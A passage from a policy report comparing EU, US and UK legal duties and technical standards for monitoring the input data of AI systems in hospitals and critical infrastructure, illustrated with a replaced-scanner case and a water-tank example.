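Operators must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If an operator has reason to think using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health or safety, it must tell the developer and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. This duty could conflict with the earlier argument for keeping the bleeding detector on, with a warning, after a new scanner has weakened its performance. The hospital could argue that the detector does not create an unacceptable risk because it never lowers a scan's priority, but if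 the hospital concludes otherwise, the Act does not allow it to continue with a warning. Excluding only the new scanner's images might be a reasonable compromise, although the Act refers to suspending the system.

The operator must keep the AI system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent it controls them. That is long enough to cover most of the plant incidents in the SANS survey described earlier. But the duty covers only logs that the AI system generates, and the evidence of a bad input is often in the scanner's service record or the plant's data historian.

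After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, the operator must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), "immediately" means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance.

### What Articles 15 and 72 require of developers

Developers must make a high-risk system accurate, robust and secure throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in its environment, which would include a noisy scanner or a frozen sensor. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err.

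This wording does not clearly cover some of the attacks described earlier. A forged tumour does not make the model misread the image, so the clause on adversarial examples arguably does not apply. A broader clause covers outsiders who alter a system's outputs "by exploiting system vulnerabilities", but the vulnerability may be in the hospital's archive, which the developer did not build. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) also identifies shortcomings in the article and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine-learning research. European standards meant to support the Act may supply some of the missing detail.

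Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could help the developer of a pump model, but it will not help the developer of a bleeding detector, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

After sale, a developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* adds that operators may supply these data. Making this optional is a weakness, because a developer can hardly detect a failure at a hospital that sends it no data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, monitoring should, where relevant, include the system's interaction with other devices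 and software, which would apply to a replaced scanner. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 of the Act, so the article formally took effect on 2 August 2026. In practice, it has little to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system also takes effect.

### Device law and NIS2

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, already applies to AI products that count as medical devices. It covers their inputs through duties on the manufacturer. If a device works in combination with other equipment, the manufacturer must make the whole combination safe and state any restrictions. The manufacturer must also reduce the risks from the software's interaction with surrounding computer systems, specify the hardware and security measures the software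 needs, and monitor the product after sale. The regulation has no equivalent of Article 26 and leaves most of a hospital's duties in using a device to national law. Member states need only encourage staff and patients to report incidents, though some make reporting compulsory.

The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm. For medical devices, the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers to report only infringements of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, so they do not have to report the same injury twice.

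The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of essential services, covers most medium-sized and large hospitals, energy companies and water utilities, as well as many device manufacturers. These organisations must manage risks to their networks and information systems, including risks from suppliers. They must also warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and submit a fuller notification within 72 hours. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country's law sets the exact duties.

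NIS2 covers many AI inputs, although it doesn't mention them explicitly. Its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the integrity or authenticity of stored, transmitted or processed data. An intruder who alters a tank reading on its way to the data historian therefore causes an incident, whether a person or a model uses the reading. The directive also covers system failures and human error. It does not require inputs to be suitable for a model, so a hospital could comply fully and still get poor results because its patients have changed since the developer trained the model.

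Taylor Wessing reports that the draft guidance gives critical infrastructure the same relief from double reporting as medical devices. The AI Act limits this relief to developers that have equivalent reporting duties of their own. A water company has such duties under NIS2, but a small software firm that sells it an AI model for its pumps may not, and would then have to report a serious incident under the AI Act.

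### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

US medical device law puts almost all the duties on the developer. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, companies seeking clearance for such a device have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide for security updates, and list the software components. The section protects inputs against intruders who exploit the device or its related systems, but it does not cover non-malicious changes in input data, such as noisier images from a new scanner.

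In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA warns that a device's performance may change as its inputs change. It suggests that developers who rely on monitoring to control this risk describe in their application how they will detect and respond to changes in inputs and performance. The draft also lists AI-specific threats, including data poisoning, inputs crafted to evade a model, data leakage and performance drift. Developers should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording. Even the final recommendations would bind a developer only if the FDA made them a condition of clearance.

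In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which signals should trigger a response and who should act on them. The request creates no duties, and its questions suggest that the agency had not settled how to divide the work between hospitals and developers.

Hospitals have narrower federal duties. Privacy law requires them to protect electronic health information from improper alteration, which covers a forged scan. They must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting a malfunction that injured nobody is voluntary.

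Power companies have stricter rules. Those that run the high-voltage grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and can be fined for violations. One of these standards, CIP-012, requires them to protect real-time data sent between control centres against unauthorised change. It does not cover the link from a substation's meters to the control centre, where false readings of the kind Liu, Ning and Reiter described could enter.

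A separate NERC standard, TOP-010, comes closer to an input-data duty. It requires transmission operators to set criteria for the quality of their real-time data, show that quality to control-room staff, and act on problems that affect their assessments of the grid. It applies whether or not the company uses AI, and unlike Article 26 it is already in force. Water companies have no equivalent duty. Federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including computers, but sets no standard for sensor data.

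The UK has no general AI law that imposes duties on input data. Medical device manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, under rules that became stricter in June 2025. The NIS Regulations 2018 require large energy and water companies and many NHS bodies to manage cyber risks. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires hospitals to assess the clinical risks of the health software they use, which gives them a reason to reassess a model when they replace the scanner that supplies its images.

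### The replaced scanner

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital replaces its CT scanner, and its AI detector then finds only 70% of bleeds, down from 86%. Nobody notices the drop for three weeks. Then a scan that the detector should have flagged waits in the queue, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The AI Act applies in full because the developer first sold the product after August 2028.

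| Task | EU hospital | EU developer | US hospital | US developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitor as the instructions require | Collect and analyse performance data | No general FDA duty | Investigate complaints; monitor if clearance requires it |
| Report | Tell the developer at once, then the authority | Report to the device authority within 10 or 15 days | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | Report to the FDA within 30 days |
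| Repair | Suspend use if the risk is unacceptable | Correct, disable or withdraw the product | No specific duty | Correct the fault; seek new clearance for a significant change |

In the EU, responsibility depends largely on whether the instructions listed the new scanner as compatible. If they listed other scanners but not this one, the hospital used the detector outside its instructions and broke Article 26. The developer could also argue that its product had not malfunctioned. If the scanner was on the list, the hospital followed the instructions, and the developer has to explain why its product was not robust to equipment it had approved. If the instructions named no scanners, both may be at fault, the developer for incomplete instructions and the hospital for changing its inputs without a check.

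Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to formally report serious incidents. Article 26 requires the hospital to alert the developer, and to make the report itself if it cannot reach the developer. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the Act's reporting duties as applying only to developers, which leaves out the hospital's duties under Article 26.

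The scanner's manufacturer probably has nothing to repair, since its machine works as designed. The hospital can go back to the old scan settings or exclude the new images, but it should be wary of retraining the model, because a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its developer and takes on all of a developer's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original developer would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

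A US hospital would not have broken any FDA rule by failing to notice. The developer could retrain the model without a new application if the FDA had already approved a plan for that kind of change. Otherwise, the developer may need a new clearance, and the hospital would have to do without the detector on that scanner in the meantime.

If the same failure had happened in December 2026, the EU hospital's duties would have come from national law, and the developer's duties would have come from the Medical Device Regulation.

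### Who should have to notice?

The case for putting more of the duty on operators is that they learn of changes first. The hospital ordered the scanner and knows the day it went into use, while the developer may learn of it only from a complaint. Its radiologists' diagnoses would also give the hospital 60 confirmed bleeds in six days, enough to reveal the drop, and it could count them without knowing how the model works.

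A small hospital that sees one bleed a day would need two months to collect the same evidence. It may have no one to do the analysis, it cannot examine the model, and published documents often omit which scanners the developer tested. A developer with 20 such customers, all using the new scanner, could collect 60 cases in three days by pooling their results, and could also test the scanner once for all of them. But it can do neither unless hospitals tell it about the new scanner and send it confirmed diagnoses, which are sensitive health data.

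The AI Act assigns the duty on inputs to whoever controls them, but that party may not be able to recognise a problem. A hospital can choose a scanner without knowing that the choice affects the model. US rules instead hold the developer responsible for the product, even though its inputs can change without the developer's knowledge. A more workable division would require hospitals to announce equipment changes and share results, and developers to state which equipment they have tested and check the rest.

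The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a developer liable for harm from a missing safety update. It does not specify when a hospital must warn the developer. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a developer and the companies that supply parts of its system, but not with the hospital that supplies the inputs. Hospitals therefore have to use the purchase contract to provide for advance notice of a new scanner, a test on local scans before the scanner is used, and a deadline for the developer's answer. A large hospital group can insist on these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the developer's standard ones.

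## Technical standards and official guidance

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A hospital or water company that wants firm terms in a purchase contract can cite a published standard instead of writing its own. There is plenty of material on securing data, much less on describing inputs, and hardly any on how sensitive an input alarm should be.

### What exists in December 2026

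Several of the documents written for AI are still drafts. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's main cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST (2026) has outlined an "overlay", a selection of its standard security controls adapted to predictive AI. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) is a draft revision of an existing guide. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

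An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October but did not change its older documents.

In the table, "describe" means stating which inputs a system may accept, "secure" means protecting them, and "monitor" means looking for anomalies in use.

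| Document | Issuer | Status in December 2026 | Sector | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for AI in OT | CISA and eight partner agencies | Published 2025 | Infrastructure | Secure, monitor; describe in part |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Preliminary draft | All | Secure, monitor |
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | NIST | Outline; final versions planned for 2027 | All | Secure, monitor |
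| Critical infrastructure profile | NIST | Concept note | Infrastructure | None yet |
| SP 800-82 revision 4 | NIST | Draft; comments closed 30 November | Infrastructure | Secure, monitor (networks) |
| EN 304 223, earlier TS 104 223 | ETSI | Published 2025 | All | Secure, monitor; describe in part |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft | High-risk AI in the EU | Secure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Published 2023 | All | All three, as management processes |
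| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Draft in 2025; check for publication | All | Secure |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | Published 2024 | Safety-related systems | Describe and monitor in part |
| IEC 62443 series | IEC | Published in parts | Industrial control | Secure; basic input checks |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | IEC | Published 2021 | Health software | Secure |
| CR515 | AAMI | Published 2025 | Medical devices | Secure, monitor |
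| Responsible use of AI in healthcare | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Published 2025 | Hospitals | Secure; monitor performance |

### The nine agencies' guidance for plants

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is the closest fit for the water company. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second principle, CISA tells operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before considering AI.

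The main advice on inputs comes under the fourth principle. Operators should list their AI components and everything that relies on them, then log and monitor the components' inputs and outputs. They should also set safe operating bounds, so that staff know when equipment needs maintenance or when to restore a system from a backup. CISA expects operators to begin with fixed limits and move to anomaly detection for subtler faults as they gain experience. This order makes sense because operators can apply fixed limits from the first day, before they have the reference data that a learned detector needs.

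Operators should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. CISA gives the example of an AI system whose outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. The water company also needs a trigger based on inputs, because a false level reading can still lead to plausible recommendations. It might return to fixed rules whenever two level sensors differ by more than ten centimetres for five minutes, provided those rules use a reading it still trusts.

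The guidance gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures, with numerical targets for almost everything except alarms. The model has to give 30 days' warning, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%, and data collection may not exceed 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms only have to be "rare" and give staff enough context to act on them, so an engineer would have to decide what "rare" means.

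CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. It also wants operators to be able to turn AI features on and off, and to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. A water company can write both requirements into its vendor contracts.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing. They point operators to three ETSI documents, including TS 104 223, but tell them to judge for themselves whether such standards apply to their plants. The guidance imposes no requirements. Its acknowledged contributors include Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which sell monitoring products. These companies stand to gain from its advice to monitor more, but less obviously from its advice to consider simpler technology first.

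### NIST's unfinished work

The Cyber AI Profile lists security outcomes, such as keeping logs, and gives each a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3. In one of the most useful entries for input monitoring, Megas and colleagues give top priority to recording a system's detection thresholds and other settings in use, along with the usual logs. If a technician raises the threshold on the hospital's scan detector in March, an investigator in June can use these records to see why it missed a faulty scan in April.

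They also warn that a weakness found in a model, such as susceptibility to a particular harmful input, may exist in its earlier versions too. Restoring an earlier version would then not remove the weakness, which is a good reason to keep a fallback that doesn't use AI.

NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft that year. The project's web page, *Cyber AI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no newer draft. In *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report that participants in the January discussions raised the need for consistent terms and offered ideas for more specific guidance and worked examples.

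The overlay outline is closer to the water company's situation. One of its two examples is a model that analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automatically creates work orders. The operator then updates the model with records of which maintenance proved necessary. A false vibration reading could therefore cause an unnecessary repair and, if nobody corrects the record, affect later predictions.

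NIST has drafted text for 11 controls, including real-time monitoring. The controls most relevant to inputs are on a longer list that does not yet explain them. They include validating inputs, accepting them only from trusted sources in approved formats, tracking their origin, and failing safely. The overlay also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's controls for systems of moderate importance in place, and adopting those would be a large project for a small water company. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays. It had planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026, but in late October its project page still offered only the January outline.

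The critical infrastructure profile is at an even earlier stage and has no requirements yet. In the April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley promise measurable steps and attention to old equipment. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the accompanying announcement, describes a profile that will help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. If the profile includes a template for input specifications, operators could use it instead of each writing their own.

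The draft of SP 800-82 revision 4, released on 21 September 2026, covers the equipment around the AI system. NIST has added guidance on water and wastewater systems and on building automation, which includes hospital ventilation, and has expanded its advice on network monitoring. Its summary of the changes does not mention AI. The water company can use the guide to protect the path a tank reading travels, but will need other sources to decide whether the reading is plausible.

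### ETSI's baseline

ETSI first published its baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted them as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The standard contains 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal.

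ETSI assigns duties to several roles, including the "system operator", who puts an AI system into use or maintains it, and the "data custodian", who controls the data's permissions and integrity. At the example hospital, the team that runs the image archive could be the data custodian. Naming that team in advance would help settle who has to act when a detector finds altered scans.

The strength of each duty depends on one word. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the main requirements that affect inputs, a system operator has to:

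- make sure, together with the developer, that the system can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and its own failure;
- test the system before putting it into use;
- give the system only the access to other systems that it needs;
- maintain tested plans for incidents and recovery;
- log system and user actions.

ETSI's principle on monitoring has one firm requirement, which is to keep logs. It only recommends analysing them for anomalies, so a hospital could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs. ETSI also requires checking and cleaning inputs, but ties this to the model's design and later revisions, so the requirement doesn't clearly oblige anyone to check each scan as it arrives.

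The baseline in EN 304 223 is weakest on describing inputs. Developers "should" document a system's intended scope, limitations and possible failures, so a vendor can comply without listing the scanners it tested. A hospital that cites the standard in a contract should make these recommendations binding and add the details from its own input specification.

Compliance with EN 304 223 does not establish compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

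### Standards for the AI Act and for industrial safety

Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant to support the Act. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282, and related drafts cover logging, robustness and dataset quality. These standards are mainly for developers, so hospitals will benefit mostly through better products and instructions. Until the final texts are available, hospitals should not accept a claim of conformity with them as evidence that a product is secure.

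ISO/IEC 42001 applies to operators as well as developers. It sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, much as other ISO standards do for quality, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. Its controls cover data quality, the origin of data, monitoring in operation and event logs. A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible for these tasks, but weak evidence that a particular detector works, because the standard sets no detection rate for an auditor to check. ISO/IEC 27090 is intended as more specific guidance on threats to AI systems. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, described earlier, provides measures of data quality but does not set limits for them.

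Functional safety, the field concerned with whether protective systems work when needed, applies to models that could cause physical harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how far engineers can show its reliability with existing methods. At the water company, the safety function could remain a simple float switch that stops the pumps at a set level, whatever the AI recommends. Engineers could then assess the switch with ordinary methods, without having to prove that the pump model is always right. TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a follow-up, the TS 22440 series, to provide more definite rules.

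The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant owners, integrators and equipment suppliers. One system requirement is that a control system validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect the process. Although IEC did not write this requirement for AI, it is closer to a duty to check live inputs than anything in ETSI's baseline. A range check on the tank reading might satisfy it, but that check would accept a false reading of 3.2 metres.

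### Documents for medicine

IEC 81001-5-1 covers security throughout the life of health software, but the activities it specifies are mainly for the developer. A hospital can ask a vendor whether it follows the standard and, separately, how the product handles an unsuitable scan.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) deals with AI more directly in its CR515 report. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the report lists 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning, including inputs crafted to mislead a model and tampering with its outputs. CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's standard on security risks, and ties the assessment of each threat to patient safety. AAMI wrote both documents for manufacturers, but a hospital could ask a vendor for its threat assessment and check whether it includes images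 that arrive on discs from other clinics.

The FDA has recognised CR515. The law firm reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices. Some of the questions were about products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The firm bases this report on its own clients and gives no count, but the USB example is relevant to hospitals that accept scans on portable media.

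The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for hospitals in September 2025. Its seven elements include data security, ongoing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is useful to a hospital committee deciding who reviews an AI tool and how often. It is not a technical specification, so the committee would still need the developer and its own imaging staff to choose checks for slice thickness or image noise.

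### Four versions of one requirement

The table compares what four documents contain on monitoring inputs for anomalies.

| Source | Strength of the advice | What to monitor | Metric, threshold or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Recommendation | Inputs and outputs of AI components | Names a statistical method, but applies it to outputs and gives no limit |
| ETSI | "Should" | Logs, for anomalies, drift or poisoning | None |
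| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | "May", with priority 1 | Inputs and outputs, for attacks and odd behaviour | None |
| NIST, overlay outline | Optional control | Activity around the data and model, for attempts at poisoning or evasion | Thresholds that the organisation defines |

None of the four gives a water company a number to enter into its software. CISA comes closest by naming statistical process control, the family of methods that includes the CUSUM chart, but the operator still has to choose the chart's limit.

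The documents also differ in which problems they cover. The two NIST drafts deal with cybersecurity, so a sensor jammed by limescale is largely outside their scope. CISA also covers physical safety and gradual loss of accuracy, and ETSI mentions data drift. A company that followed only the NIST drafts could be good at detecting intruders but have no way to detect its most common faults.

The Cyber AI Profile puts monitoring in its highest priority group but states only that inputs "may" be monitored. Under that wording, an auditor could not fail a hospital for leaving inputs unmonitored. NIST is still revising the draft and could fix this by changing "may" to "should" and adding one example for images and one for sensor readings.

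### General or sector-specific standards?

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the baseline as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, in fields including critical infrastructure, healthcare and finance. One practical argument for shared requirements is that a cloud company running models for both a hospital and a water utility can follow one set of rules for passwords, logs and updates. Data poisoning also works in much the same way in both places. Small sectors lack the experts to write and maintain their own standards, and if each sector had its own, a hospital with its own ventilation controls would have to reconcile two sets.

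The agencies admit that AI standards mostly suit office systems, which is one reason to write sector standards. Blocking a suspicious message may be harmless in a billing department but dangerous when the message is a command to close a valve. Sheh and Stanley ask operators which existing policies need reinterpreting before they make sense for infrastructure, which suggests that NIST does not expect general rules to transfer unchanged. Sector standards can also use facts specific to their field. A water standard could require a comparison of tank level with inflow and outflow, while a radiology standard could require a list of tested scanners and slice thicknesses.

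The dispute is easier to settle one task at a time. Rules for logging, access and signatures depend little on what the data mean, so a general standard can cover most of them, with exceptions for equipment that has to respond within milliseconds. How inputs should be described and monitored depends heavily on the physical process or the patient. ETSI's requirement to withstand "unexpected inputs" is sound everywhere, but radiographers need more specific guidance to know that it covers a neck scan labelled as a head scan.

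The best arrangement would be a general baseline with short sector supplements, but an operator can't wait for them because NIST's infrastructure profile has no draft. For now, the water company could use EN 304 223 for its contract, IEC 62443 for its control network and CISA's guidance for its fallback, and write the tank's limits itself.

### Should standards contain numbers?

Supporters of numerical thresholds can point out that, without them, an operator can comply with "monitor for anomalies" by setting an alarm that never goes off. A set number would let auditors check compliance and buyers compare products. It would help small operators most, because they are least able to work out their own limits.

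Functional safety standards show that reliability targets can be numerical. IEC 61508, the main standard in that field, has four levels for protective functions that rarely have to act. At the lowest level, the function must fail in fewer than one in ten demands, and at the highest in fewer than one in 10,000. The operator chooses the level according to the danger. Engineers can estimate these rates because they have long records of how valves and relays fail. There is no comparable record of attacks on AI inputs, and such attacks do not occur at random.

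The stronger objection is that the same numerical limit has different effects in different places. If a standard allowed a false alarm rate of 1% per input, the hospital with 200 head scans a day would get two false alarms a day. A water company that checks a single tank once a minute would get about 14 a day, and one that checks 50 tanks that often would get about 720. The usual cut-offs for the population stability index have the same problem.

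A high required detection rate would also require many tests to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one fault in 100, a company would have to insert about 300 test faults, and the detector would have to catch them all. This is feasible with copies of old tank readings. For altered scans, the company would have to create and review about 300 realistic examples, and the result would apply only to the kinds of alteration tested.

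A standard could avoid most of these problems by prescribing the test and letting the operator set the pass mark. It might require every operator to run the kind of test described earlier, inserting a fixed set of faults into a copy of its own data. The operator would then have to report the share of faults detected, the delay, and the number of false alarms per day instead of per input, along with the threshold it chose and why. An auditor could repeat the test, and a hospital could compare two vendors on its own scans.

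Numerical limits are still appropriate where physics or the developer's tests determine them, such as the height of a tank or the thickest scan slices tested. A standard need not specify these values, but it could require the developer and operator to record them before the system goes into use.
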